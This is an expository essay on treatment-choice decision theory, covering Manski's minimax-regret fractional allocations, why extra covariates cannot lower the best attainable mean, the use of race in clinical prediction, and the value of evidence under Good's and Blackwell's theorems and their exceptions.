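Let δ be the share of patients who receive B. If B's true rate is .3, the planner should have given everyone A, and regret is .2δ. If B's true rate is .8, the planner should have given everyone B, and regret is .3(1 − δ). Any rate in between produces less regret than one of these extremes. The first expression rises with δ and the second falls, so maximum regret is smallest where they are equal, at δ = .6.

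**Regret when A's recovery rate is .5 and B's is between .3 and .8**

| Share given B | Regret if B's rate is .3 | Regret if B's rate is .8 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | .30 | .30 |
| .6 | .12 | .12 | .12 |
| 1 | .20 | 0 | .20 |

Giving B to 60 per cent of patients therefore cuts maximum regret from .20, under the better of the two singleton rules, to .12. With a known rate α and an unknown rate between L and H, where α lies between them, the share of patients given B that minimises maximum regret is (H − α)/(H − L). Manski compares the split to an investor's diversified portfolio. The split guarantees that some patients get the worse drug, but it rules out the larger error of giving that drug to everyone.

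Manski proves that with two treatments, each of which is better in some possible state, the minimax-regret rule is fractional under a mild continuity condition, whatever the shape of f. The result does not always hold with three treatments. If a third drug had the same recovery rate as the 60:40 split in every state, giving it to everyone would also have a maximum regret of .12.

The split depends on the planner's criterion as well as on ambiguity. A planner who assigned probabilities to B's possible rates and maximised the expected mean would give everyone the same drug, except in a tie. A maximin planner, who compares only the worst possible outcomes, would give everyone A, since A guarantees .5 and B might yield .3. The minimax-regret split also depends on the range of rates the planner considers possible. If B's highest possible rate were .6 instead of .8, the share receiving B would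 fall from 60 to 33 per cent. Manski finds minimax regret appealing because it keeps the planner fairly close to the best result in every state, but he does not claim that every planner should use it.

A planner usually has some data on the treatments, but the best rule can still involve lotteries. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider a policymaker who must decide whether to adopt a policy in one country using noisy estimates of its effects in others. The policymaker assumes only that the policy has similar effects, within a known limit, in countries with similar characteristics. Even with perfect estimates from the other countries, the policymaker might then not know whether the policy would help.

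If the effect in the policymaker's country could differ from the effect in the most similar country by more than about 1.25 standard errors of the estimate from that similar country, infinitely many rules achieve the lowest possible maximum regret. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that all such rules must randomise for some values of the data if the share of people treated depends only on that estimate and never falls as it rises. Rules that never randomise could come close to the lowest maximum regret, but they would have to switch back and forth between treating everyone and treating no one as the estimates rose.

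These equally good rules can lead to different policies. Under one, the share treated rises in a straight line from zero to one as the estimate increases, and the planner randomises only if the data do not determine the sign of the effect. Under another, the planner always randomises, though the share treated approaches one for large estimates. With Montiel Olea and colleagues' illustrative figures, a planner with an estimate of 19 would treat everyone under the first rule but only about 90 per cent under the second. They recommend the first because it randomises least often, which suits policymakers reluctant to treat similar people differently.

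Small samples alone do not make it better to split the population between treatments. If welfare is linear and the trial sampled the population to be treated, leaving only sampling error, the planner can ignore rules that split the population, except at a single cutoff in the trial results. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) shows that splitting can be better if the planner gives large regrets more than proportional weight.

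### Learning and fairness

Random assignment can also help a planner to learn. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines x-pox arriving in two waves. If the planner splits the first wave between the treatments, the planner can see which one works and give it to everyone in the second wave. In this extreme case the planner would learn as much by giving b to the whole first wave, because if those patients died, a would have to be the cure. But a planner can usually learn little about one drug from the results for another, so must use both to compare them.

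Kitagawa, Lopez and Rowley (2023), in *Stochastic treatment choice with empirical welfare updating*, point out that carrying out a randomised rule produces a new experiment, because chance decides which treatment people with the same covariates get. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, extends minimax regret to a planner who treats successive cohorts and can revise the share assigned to each treatment as evidence comes in. He has also suggested that the US Food and Drug Administration could allow limited sales of a promising new drug and raise the limit as the evidence improved, instead of choosing between full approval and none.

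Learning has no value to a planner who already knows the conditional means. Keeping 25 of the 250 young patients with the marker on drug A would reduce expected recoveries by 7.5, and the planner would learn nothing that isn't already in the table. The argument for randomising to learn applies only when the planner is unsure of the means and will treat more people later.

Fairness can count for or against a lottery. Under the principle of "equal treatment of equals", people with the same relevant characteristics should be treated alike, but a randomised rule gives them different treatments. Manski replies that a lottery satisfies the principle if equal treatment means an equal chance of each treatment. Democracies accept this for jury service and the American Green Card lottery, and did so for the Vietnam draft. They also allow randomised clinical trials, although prevailing medical ethics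 permits these only when nobody knows which treatment is better.

The reply is most convincing when there are too few doses for everyone. The 250 old patients with the marker have equal claims to the remaining 150 doses of B, and a lottery gives each of them a 60 per cent chance. Choosing patients in alphabetical order would produce the same expected number of recoveries if names are unrelated to how patients respond, but those at the end of the alphabet would have no chance of getting B. Without a shortage, a lottery has no such advantage, because giving B to all the young patients with the marker also treats them equally, and more of them recover than under a lottery.

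Kitagawa and colleagues mention a related idea of fairness, that people with similar characteristics should have similar chances of treatment. A cutoff violates it, since patients just above and just below the cutoff are almost alike but receive different care. A planner can instead let the probability of treatment rise gradually around the cutoff, with little loss of welfare. In the earlier example of a preventive treatment, deciding by a coin toss for a patient with a 12 per cent risk would reduce welfare by only .01.

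## Why more covariates cannot lower the best attainable mean

If a planner knows the conditional means, observing another covariate cannot lower the highest population mean the planner can attain. In the invented population, the best rule gives a recovery rate of .575 if the planner observes nothing about the patients, .60 if the planner observes their age, and .65 if the planner observes both age and the marker.

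The general result compares the covariates x with a coarser version, w(x), that merges some of their values. If x is age and marker, w(x) could be age alone. If x is a blood-pressure reading, w(x) could be "high" or "normal". Anyone who knows x can work out w(x), but usually not the reverse. Observing no covariates is the extreme case, in which w(x) is the same for everyone. In his 1998 paper, Manski states the result as

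E{max over t of E[y(t)|x]} ≥ E{max over t of E[y(t)|w(x)]}.

The left side is the best mean outcome a planner can attain when seeing x, and the right side is the best when seeing only w(x). A law that forbids the planner to use a covariate in effect replaces x with w(x), so it cannot raise the best attainable mean.

### Jensen's inequality

Manski derives the result from Jensen's inequality, which applies to convex functions. A function is convex if its value at any weighted average of two points is never higher than the same weighted average of its values at those points. Squaring is convex. For example, the square of the average of 1 and 3 is 4, while the average of their squares is 5. Jensen's inequality extends this from two points to any random quantity Z with a mean. If f is convex, then E[f(Z)] ≥ f(E[Z]).

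The maximum is also a convex function. Among young patients, the recovery rates under A and B are (.70, .60) without the marker and (.50, .80) with it. These pairs average (.60, .70), whose maximum is .70, while their separate maxima, .70 and .80, average .75. A planner who averages first must give both groups the same drug. One who takes the maximum first can choose a drug for each group, including the same drug for both, so the average of the maxima cannot be lower than the maximum of the averages.

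The earlier choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment illustrates this. The best attainable welfare for a patient with probability p of illness is the larger of 1 − p and .9. As p rises from 0 to .10, this falls in a straight line from 1 to .9, then stays flat, so the graph bends upwards at the 10 per cent threshold.

Suppose half of a group has a risk of 4 per cent and the other half a risk of 12 per cent. A doctor who cannot tell the halves apart knows only the average risk of 8 per cent and chooses surveillance for everyone, which gives a mean welfare of .92. If the doctor can tell them apart, she chooses surveillance for the first half (.96) and aggressive treatment for the second (.90), which gives a mean of .93. If the risks were 7 and 9 per cent, surveillance would be the better choice for both halves, and the mean would be .92 with or without the extra information.

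Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, apply Jensen's inequality to this kind of decision. They consider a doctor who knows the risk of illness given some characteristics, such as age, and is deciding whether to use another, such as race. The algebra is the same for any additional characteristic.

### An elementary proof

The result also follows from the law of iterated expectations, without Jensen's inequality. Take the people who share one value of w, and choose any single treatment s.

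1. For every x in this group, the highest conditional mean is at least the mean under s: max over t of E[y(t)|x] ≥ E[y(s)|x].
2. Average both sides over the values of x in the group. The right side becomes E[y(s)|w], the group's mean outcome if everyone in it receives s.
3. This holds for every choice of s, so it holds for the treatment with the highest E[y(s)|w].
4. Average over the values of w, weighting each by its share of the population. The result is the inequality.

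In the invented population, let w be age. A planner who also sees the marker gives young patients A if they lack it and B if they have it, and (.70 + .80)/2 = .75 of them recover. If they all took the same drug, .60 would recover with A and .70 with B. Among old patients, the recovery rate is (.60 + .50)/2 = .55 if the planner sees the marker, compared with .50 if they all take A and .45 if they all take B. Seeing the marker therefore raises the best attainable recovery rate from .70 to .75 among the young and from .50 to .55 among the old. The two age groups are equally large, so the best attainable population mean rises from .60 to .65.

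### Imitating a planner who sees less

In his 1999 working paper, Manski gives a shorter argument. A planner who sees x can still follow any rule based on w(x), by computing w(x) and ignoring the rest of x. Every rule feasible with w(x) is therefore also feasible with x, and adding options cannot make the best one worse.

In the invented population, the best of the four singleton rules based on age gives B to the young and A to the old, and has a recovery rate of .60. This rule is also one of the 16 singleton rules based on age and marker, so the best of those 16 must have a recovery rate of at least .60.

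Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, use this imitation argument to combine a doctor's judgement with an algorithm's. Doctors often notice things about a patient that nobody records, so even an algorithm based on a perfect experiment may do worse than they do. But the treatment a doctor intends to give reflects some of this information, and the planner can treat it as another covariate. A rule that uses both the recorded covariates and the doctor's intention can match the algorithm's choices or the doctor's. The best such rule is therefore at least as good as either, and the paper shows that it is sometimes strictly better than both.

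For example, suppose no blood test is available and the planner sees only age. A doctor guesses from a patient's appearance whether the marker is present, and intends to give B when the guess is yes and A when it is no. The guess is right 70 per cent of the time in every group. Following the doctor for all patients cures 5,975 in 10,000, while the best age-based rule cures 6,000. The best rule that uses both age and the doctor's intention follows the doctor for old patients and gives B to all young ones, which cures 6,025. The doctor's intention is useful even though following it for everyone does worse than the age-based rule. Even a doctor who was usually wrong could be useful, because the planner could do the opposite.

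### How far each proof reaches

The elementary proof assumes that the planner can give every group its own best treatment and that the population mean is the average of the groups' means. The imitation argument needs neither assumption, so it also covers problems where the planner cannot choose each group's treatment separately.

The result also holds when, for example, a treatment is in limited supply. With only 250 doses of B for 1,000 patients, a planner who sees age would give them to a random half of the young, and the recovery rate would be .575. A planner who also sees the marker could do the same, but does better by giving all the doses to young patients with the marker, which raises the rate to .625.

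The argument also holds when one person's treatment affects another's outcome. In the earlier example of four people in a ring, a planner who cannot tell them apart and must give them all the same treatment does best by treating nobody. A planner who sees where each person stands can still treat nobody, but can also treat two neighbours, who both gain.

The same argument applies to objectives other than the mean, such as the average outcome of the worst-off quarter or a nonlinear function of the population's recovery rate. As long as the planner judges rules by the same objective before and after observing the new covariate, the planner can still use the old best rule and do as well as before.

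The elementary proof covers fewer problems than the imitation argument, but it gives a stronger result where it applies. The imitation argument shows only that the planner's overall objective cannot fall, so it allows for the possibility that the young gain while the old lose. The elementary proof rules this out because it establishes the inequality within each value of w before averaging.

Both arguments assume that the planner knows the consequences of each rule. A planner who does not know them may use the new covariate to pick a worse rule than before, and the worst rule based on x is at least as bad as the worst based on w(x). Manski (2004) therefore calls the use of covariates "a more subtle matter" when the planner has only sample data.

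This result also assumes that observing the covariate changes nothing else. A test may cost money or harm the patient, so the planner must subtract any such losses from the gain. Manski describes the gain in welfare as the most the planner should be willing to pay to observe the covariate.

Observing a covariate sometimes changes it. Laurendeau and colleagues point out that doctors have little reason to form or report an intention if an algorithm makes the decision, and that their reports may become unreliable after the algorithm repeatedly overrules them. The planner would then no longer see the information that made the intention useful.

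Their solution, for treatments with several stages, is to let the doctor decide until some point and then switch to an algorithm, which can use the doctor's earlier choices. Because these choices are real decisions, the doctor has a reason to make them carefully. A trial of anticoagulant dosing by Poller and colleagues (1998) came close to this design. Physicians chose the dose for the first three weeks for 79 per cent of patients assigned to a computer algorithm, until the computer had enough history for clinicians to trust it.

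### When the gain is more than zero

Without budgets or interactions, observing x instead of w(x) raises the best attainable mean exactly when, for some value of w, no single treatment is best for every x with that value. A treatment that ties for best counts as best.

The elementary proof shows why. For a given value of w, let s be the treatment that the planner would choose without seeing x. The gain from seeing x is the average, over the people with that w, of

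max over t of E[y(t)|x] − E[y(s)|x].

This difference is never negative, so its average is zero only if the difference is zero for every x. In that case s is best for every x, and the planner has no reason to change anyone's treatment.

In the invented population, a planner who sees age can attain a higher recovery rate by also observing the marker. Age does not help a planner who already sees the marker, because the best rule based on both covariates depends only on the marker. That planner can follow the rule without seeing age and attain a recovery rate of .65.

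Age still affects how much patients gain. Among patients with the marker, B cures an extra 30 per cent of the young but only an extra 10 per cent of the old. Such differences do not matter to a planner who can give everyone the better drug.

Observing age does matter when the drug is scarce. With 250 doses of B, a planner who sees only the marker would hold a lottery among the 500 patients who have the marker, and the recovery rate would be .60. A planner who also sees age would give all the doses to young patients with the marker, which would raise the rate to .625. A covariate can therefore be valuable when doses are limited, even if it never changes which treatment is best for anyone.

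### Who gains and who may lose

Without a capacity limit, every group the planner can distinguish has at least as high a mean outcome under the best rule as under any other rule, including the one the planner followed before seeing the new covariate.

**Recovery rates under the best rule, by what the planner observes**

| Group | Nothing | Age | Age and marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, without marker | .60 | .60 | .70 |
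| Young, with marker | .80 | .80 | .80 |
| Old, without marker | .40 | .60 | .60 |
| Old, with marker | .50 | .40 | .50 |
| Whole population | .575 | .60 | .65 |

When a planner who observes age begins to observe the marker too, two of the four groups gain and the other two stay the same. But when a planner who observed nothing begins to observe age, old patients with the marker lose. The planner switches all old patients from B to A. This raises the overall recovery rate of old patients from .45 to .50 but lowers the rate among those with the marker from .50 to .40. The guarantee covers only groups that the planner can tell apart, and this planner cannot see who has the marker.

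Some people can also do worse in a group that gains on average. When the planner observes the marker, 250 young patients without it get A instead of B, and 25 more of them recover. Even so, as many as 75 of the 250 might have recovered on B but not on A. Manski's planner cares about the distribution of outcomes in the population, not about what happens to particular people.

The guarantee for groups is central to a dispute over whether doctors should use race to predict illness. Critics fear that doing so will direct care away from minority patients. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani reply that patients of all races do at least as well on average when doctors use race along with other characteristics, even if race is only a rough proxy for the causes of disease. Their model assumes that doctors know the risks, that one patient's care does not affect another's health, and that there is enough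 treatment for everyone.

A group can gain by receiving less care. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, fitted a model of diabetes risk that used only age and body mass index. It underestimated the risk for Asian people and overestimated it for White people, so it failed to recommend screening for some Asian people who needed it and recommended screening for some White people who did not. Adding race to the model slightly increased the expected benefit for both groups.

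For the same reason, Coots and colleagues argue against requiring equal screening rates. A common guideline for lung cancer recommends screening people whose risk is above 2 per cent, where the expected benefits equal the expected harms. In their data, 62 per cent of White people, about 35 per cent of Asian and Hispanic people, and 74 per cent of Black people are above this cutoff. Screening 62 per cent of every group would require lowering the cutoff to 1.2 per cent for Asian and Hispanic people and raising it to about 2.6 per cent for Black people. Many Asian and Hispanic people would then be screened even though screening does them more harm than good, and some Black people who would benefit would not be screened.

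People who care about disparities may object to using race in treatment decisions even if it improves every group's average health. Manski and colleagues describe a patient who would be healthier on A but would rather both patients in a pair take B than be the only one to take A. The imitation argument still applies to a planner who takes such preferences into account, because the planner can observe race and still treat everyone alike, provided that observing it has no other effect. That condition may not hold here, because using race in medicine could itself cause stigma or encourage the belief that racial differences are biological. Coots and colleagues consider the size of these harms an open question.

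When supply is limited, a new covariate can harm a whole group that the planner can identify. In the example with 250 doses of B, a planner who sees only the marker gives every patient who has it a 50 per cent chance of a dose. Among these patients, the recovery rate is .65 for the young and .45 for the old. A planner who also sees age gives all the doses to the young, which raises their rate to .80 and lowers the rate for the old to .40. The young gain 37.5 expected recoveries and the old lose 12.5, so the population mean rises.

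Sunada and Izumi find a similar pattern when they apply their method to school voucher data. The estimated benefit is slightly smaller for boys than for girls, so a rule that uses age and sex gives vouchers to all girls aged 10 to 12 before the supply runs out among the 12-year-old boys. A planner who saw only age could not give the girls priority.

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, compare ample and scarce supply of interventions for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, assuming that the risk models that include race are accurate. When everyone who would benefit can have the intervention, the groups that gain most from including race are those whose risks the models without it estimate least accurately. When the intervention is scarce, including race in the heart disease and lung cancer models gives higher-risk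 Black patients more priority and lower-risk Hispanic, Asian and White patients less.

Their heart disease example limits statins, which lower cholesterol, to patients with a risk above 12 per cent, although patients with a risk above 7.5 per cent would benefit. If including race lowers a patient's estimated risk from 13 to 11 per cent, that patient loses a drug that is still worth taking. Without the limit, the same change in the estimate would not change the patient's treatment.

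The conflict is sharpest for kidney transplants, because a kidney given to one patient is not available to another. Older equations for kidney function included race and gave Black patients higher estimates than otherwise similar White patients, which lowered their priority for a transplant. Coots, Linn and colleagues regard these estimates as largely accurate, but accept that policymakers may still want some parity between groups. They would prefer policymakers to address that trade-off directly rather than use an equation that underestimates Black patients' kidney function and could lead to overtreatment.

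### Covariates that are not nested

The inequality compares x only with coarser versions of itself, so it does not rank age against the marker. Neither determines the other, so a planner who sees only the marker cannot follow a rule based on age. In the invented population, choosing treatments by the marker gives a recovery rate of .65, compared with .60 for age. If the young patients with the marker and the old patients without it swapped recovery rates, age would give .65 and the marker .60.

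Manski's rule for such cases is to prefer the covariate that better separates people whose best treatments differ. The number of values a covariate can take doesn't determine how useful it is, since even a random number divides patients more finely than a positive or negative test result. Some pairs that are not nested still have a fixed ranking. By Blackwell's theorem, a covariate is at least as good as a noisy version of it, so the marker is at least as good as the doctor's guess about it. For most pairs, a clinic that can afford only one of two tests has to calculate the optimised mean outcome with each and compare them.

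## The same result for a single decision-maker

A doctor with one patient can reason the same way as a planner with a population. Suppose the patient is drawn at random from the invented population, and the doctor knows neither the patient's age nor whether the patient has the marker. The patient has a .25 probability of belonging to each of the four groups, since each group makes up that share of the population. If recovery has a utility of 1 and non-recovery a utility of 0, a drug's expected utility is the patient's chance of recovery, which is .55 for A and .575 for B. If the doctor can learn whether the patient has the marker before choosing, the highest attainable expected utility rises to .65.

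For a single decision-maker, probabilities replace population shares, and expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the possible results' utilities, replaces the mean outcome. The inequality for covariates then becomes the result that seeing free evidence before choosing cannot lower the expected utility of the best choice. Philosophers call this Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967.

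A single decision-maker's probabilities may be only degrees of belief, whereas population shares are facts. Good's theorem shows that, given those beliefs, the person should expect to do at least as well by seeing free evidence before choosing. If the beliefs are badly mistaken, the person may still do worse after seeing it.

### Good's theorem

Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces Good's paper to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. If a probability is just a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, both probabilities are correct, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that a bettor who uses more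 evidence can expect to do at least as well as one who uses less.

In Good's set-up, a person must choose one of several acts, and the utility of each act depends on which of several hypotheses is true. Before choosing, the person can make an observation with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. The observation is free, meaning that making it doesn't change the available acts or their utilities. The person maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation, replacing each probability P(H) with P(H|E) after seeing a result E.

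Write V(j,k) for the expected utility of act j once the person has seen result k. The two options are worth

- choosing now: max over j of Σ P(E_k) · V(j,k)
- observing first: Σ P(E_k) · max over j of V(j,k),

where both sums run over the possible results. The elementary proof for covariates applies here, with results in place of groups: after any result, the best act is at least as good as the one the person would choose now. The two options are equal only if that act would still be a best one after every result that could occur.

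Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from, and a bet on black gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Someone who must choose now should bet, with an expected gain of .5 × 3 − .5 × 1 = 1. Someone who can first learn which urn was selected should bet only if it is X, which beforehand gives an expected gain of .5 × 3 = 1.5. If they learn that it is Y, their expected gain falls from 1 to 0, but they avoid a bet they would have lost.

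The theorem concerns gathering new evidence, but Ayer had asked about using evidence one already has. Good replied that existing evidence is like a written record, and that consulting the record is a free observation. Bradley and Steele think this confuses two principles. In their view, using all of one's evidence is part of setting up the probabilities, and only the search for more evidence is a choice that the theorem can justify.

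### Ramsey's earlier proof

Leonard Savage proved a version of the result before Good, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Good acknowledged the influence of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 treatment of the value of sample information. Torsell names an earlier predecessor, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who showed in 1931 that more information never lowers a person's total expected gains from a series of bets.

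The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proved this result in the 1920s, in a two-page manuscript published decades later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Ramsey wrote φ(p) for the best expected utility a person can attain when an unknown proposition a has probability p, and argued that φ is convex. He then considered evidence K that might change the probability of a without settling whether a is true. If the probability would become r when K is true and s when K is false, the average of φ(r) and φ(s), weighted by the chances of K and not-K, is greater than φ(p) unless K is irrelevant, so that p = r = s.

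This result is stronger than Good's because Ramsey assumed that the person can adjust the choice continuously. Suppose a doctor sets a dose between 0 and 1. The ideal dose is 1 if the patient has a disease and 0 otherwise, and utility is minus the squared distance from the ideal. The best dose is p, the probability of disease, and its expected utility is φ(p) = −p(1 − p). Evidence that is equally likely to move p from 8 per cent to 7 or 9 per cent raises expected utility by .0001. The same evidence had no value in the earlier choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment, because surveillance was best at both probabilities.

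### Blackwell's theorem

Ramsey compared having some evidence with having none. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines an experiment as a list of the probabilities of each possible result in each state of the world. A blood test for the marker is an experiment with two states, since the patient either has the marker or does not.

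Suppose one test gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the patient has the marker. A doctor with the better test can imitate the worse one by reversing each result with probability .25, without knowing whether the patient has the marker. The altered result is right with probability .9 × .75 + .1 × .25 = .70, so the 70 per cent test is a noisy copy of the 90 per cent test.

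Blackwell's theorem states that one experiment is at least as good as a second for every decision problem if and only if the second is a noisy copy of the first. The "if" direction follows from the imitation argument.

The other direction is harder to prove. Suppose each experiment has finitely many results, and β is not a noisy copy of α. Then there is a decision problem in which a person who sees β does better than one who sees α. To construct it, consider all the tables of result probabilities that a person can generate by randomising on α's results. These tables form a convex set. The table for β is outside this set, so a plane separates the two. Let each result of β stand for an act, and use the plane's coefficients as the acts' payoffs.

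In 1951 Blackwell proved the harder direction only for two states and left the general case open. According to Blackwell (1953), *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many results. The 1953 paper gave a new proof without this restriction.

For many pairs of tests, which one is more useful depends on the treatment's benefits and harms. Suppose half of the patients have a marker. Test P is positive for half of those who have it and for nobody else. Test Q is positive for everyone who has it and for half of those who do not. Neither is a noisy copy of the other. P is more useful when treating a patient without the marker is a worse error than failing to treat one who has it. For example, if a drug raises welfare by 1 unit for each patient with the marker and lowers it by 3 for each of the others, a doctor with P gains .25 per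 patient by treating those who test positive, while a doctor with Q does best to treat nobody. Q is more useful when failing to treat a patient with the marker is the worse error. If the drug instead raises welfare by 3 and lowers it by 1, the best rule gains 1.25 per patient with Q but only 1 with P.

### Mismeasured covariates

Blackwell's theorem extends the planner's inequality from merged covariates to covariates that the planner observes with error. Write x̃ for the measured value of x. If people with the same true x have the same conditional means whatever their measured value, then

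E{max over t of E[y(t)|x]} ≥ E{max over t of E[y(t)|x̃]}.

Suppose the planner for the invented population sees only a blood test, not age. Among patients with the marker, 45 per cent recover under A and 65 per cent under B. Among those without it, 65 per cent recover under A and 50 per cent under B. The test is right with the same probability q in every group, so a planner who gives B to those who test positive and A to the rest achieves a recovery rate of .65q + .475(1 − q), compared with .575 from giving B to everyone.

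**Best recovery rate with a blood test of limited accuracy**

| Accuracy of the test | Following the test | Best rule | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .650 | .650 | .075 |
| 90% | .633 | .633 | .058 |
| 70% | .598 | .598 | .023 |
| 55% | .571 | .575 | 0 |

If the test's accuracy is below about 57 per cent, B is the better drug even for patients who test negative, so the test does not help the planner choose a treatment, although it still gives some information about the marker. A planner who treated a 55 per cent test as exact would follow it and achieve a lower recovery rate than a planner with no test. To avoid this mistake, the planner needs the mean outcomes conditional on the measured value, not just those conditional on the true value.

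The condition on measurement errors also matters. Suppose the planner judges patients' ages by their appearance, and the marker makes old patients look young. The patients who look old are then the old ones without the marker, for whom A is better. Giving A to them and B to everyone else yields a recovery rate of .625, compared with .60 for the best rule based on true age. Apparent age is more useful than true age because its errors carry information about who has the marker. Blackwell's theorem does not rank apparent age against true age, since nobody could reproduce this pattern of errors by randomising on true age alone.

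### What the theorem assumes

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists three conditions for Good's theorem. The choice of act must not affect the probabilities of the states. The person must be dynamically consistent, which means that they will later carry out the plan they now consider best. Their probabilities must add up to one in the usual way, even over infinitely many possibilities. For evidence to be free in Good's sense, the observation must also leave the acts and their utilities unchanged.

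If these conditions hold, a person who observes more can always do what they would have done without observing. In each known exception, something prevents this. For example, someone who learns the ending of *Murder on the Orient Express* can no longer read it without knowing who the murderer is. Bradley and Steele reply that such evidence is not free, because it lowers the utility of reading the book.

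Other exceptions depend on how people expect to respond to evidence. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that Good's theorem assumes a person who is certain that they will update by conditionalisation and then choose the best act. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that people have good reasons to doubt that they will update this way, and that this doubt can rationally require them to refuse free and relevant information. A planner who expected to treat the 55 per cent blood test as exact would do better to refuse it. Defenders of the theorem can reply that the planner's reasoning is at fault rather than the evidence, but a planner who cannot correct that reasoning would still do better to refuse the test.

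*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to evidence that shifts probabilities without making anyone certain of anything, such as a glimpse in poor light. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds whenever a person regards the coming change of belief as genuine learning, so that their present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have afterwards. The result then follows from Jensen's inequality.

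The condition that acts do not affect the probabilities of states matters in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expects you to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A second, transparent box contains $1,000, and you may take both. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how likely good results are given that you choose it, so it recommends taking only the opaque box if the predictor is reliable. Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box first. Someone who looks will take both boxes whatever they see, so looking is evidence that the box is empty if the predictor is just as reliable for people who look. If her predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, the expected value is $900,000 if you refuse to look and $101,000 if you look. A causal decision theorist replies that looking cannot change what is in the box, and would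 take both boxes in either case.

### Preferences that are not expected utility

Under the independence principle of expected-utility theory, someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B should also prefer a 25 per cent chance of playing A to a 25 per cent chance of playing B, as long as they get the same thing otherwise. Many people's choices appear to violate this principle, as the economist Maurice Allais argued in the 1950s. For example, Ann violates it if she prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of winning cut to a quarter.

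Ann will get to choose between the first pair of gambles only if an event Z occurs, which has a probability of 25 per cent. Otherwise she gets nothing. If she learns whether Z has occurred before choosing, she will take the certain $3,000 when it has, which gives her a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 overall. If she must choose before learning, she can commit to the riskier gamble, which gives her a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. She prefers this, so she would pay a small amount not to learn about Z before choosing. Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that any violation of independence leads to some situation of this kind.

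Wakker's argument defends independence, since avoiding free information seems irrational. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, observes that the argument concerns a setting where a two-stage lottery is equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities. If Ann valued the certainty she would have after Z occurred, she might not regard the two as equivalent, and might be willing to learn.

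Lara Buchak defends a form of risk avoidance that violates independence. Her theory gives improvements over the worst possible result less weight when they are unlikely. One version weights each improvement by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she shows that it can be irrational to seek more evidence when the gains do not outweigh the risk that the evidence is misleading.

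A patient can choose between a familiar drug that gives a utility of .8 for certain and a new drug that gives 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. A free test is positive half of the time. The new drug works for 90 per cent of patients who test positive and 50 per cent of those who test negative. After a positive result, the new drug is worth .9² = .81 to this patient, so the patient chooses it. After a negative result, the patient keeps the familiar drug. Before the test, however, taking it offers a 5 per cent chance of 0, a 50 per cent chance of .8 and a 45 per cent chance of 1. This is worth .95² × .8 + .45² × .2, or about .76, so the patient prefers to refuse the test and keep the familiar drug. A patient who maximised expected utility would accept the test, which would raise expected utility from .80 to .85.

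Ann and this patient would both be willing to learn if they could commit to their original plans. Ann could decide now to take the riskier gamble if Z occurred, and the patient could decide to ignore the test result. They avoid evidence because they expect to abandon these plans once they have seen it. Whether that makes their preferences irrational is still disputed. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that if Buchak's form of risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable for the sake of accurate beliefs.

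### Imprecise probabilities

Good's theorem assumes that a person has a single probability for every event. Someone with little evidence might instead have a range of probabilities, and learning can widen that range. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that dilation can lead people to pay to avoid free evidence.

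Bradley and Steele explain the problem with a variation on the two urns. There are still ten black and ten white marbles, with ten marbles in each urn, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. Before learning which urn the coin selects, the probability of black is exactly .5, so the bet has an expected gain of 1. Once the person learns which urn it is, whether X or Y, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected gain anything from −1 to 3.

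One rule for such cases, gamma-maximin, is to choose the act with the highest minimum expected utility. A person who follows it would refuse the bet after learning which urn it is, whatever the answer, so they expect to gain nothing from learning. They would pay any amount below 1 to take the bet without learning the urn. The urn is like a covariate for which the planner knows the overall mean but not the conditional means.

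Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an act only if some other act has higher expected utility under every probability in the range. They compare the person to a committee. Mrs Black is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr White is sure that they are all in Y. Good's theorem applies to each, so each would want to learn the urn if they could decide alone whether to bet. But neither controls what the committee does afterwards. For Mrs Black, learning has an expected value of 1.5 if the committee bets only on X, but −0.5 if it bets only on Y.

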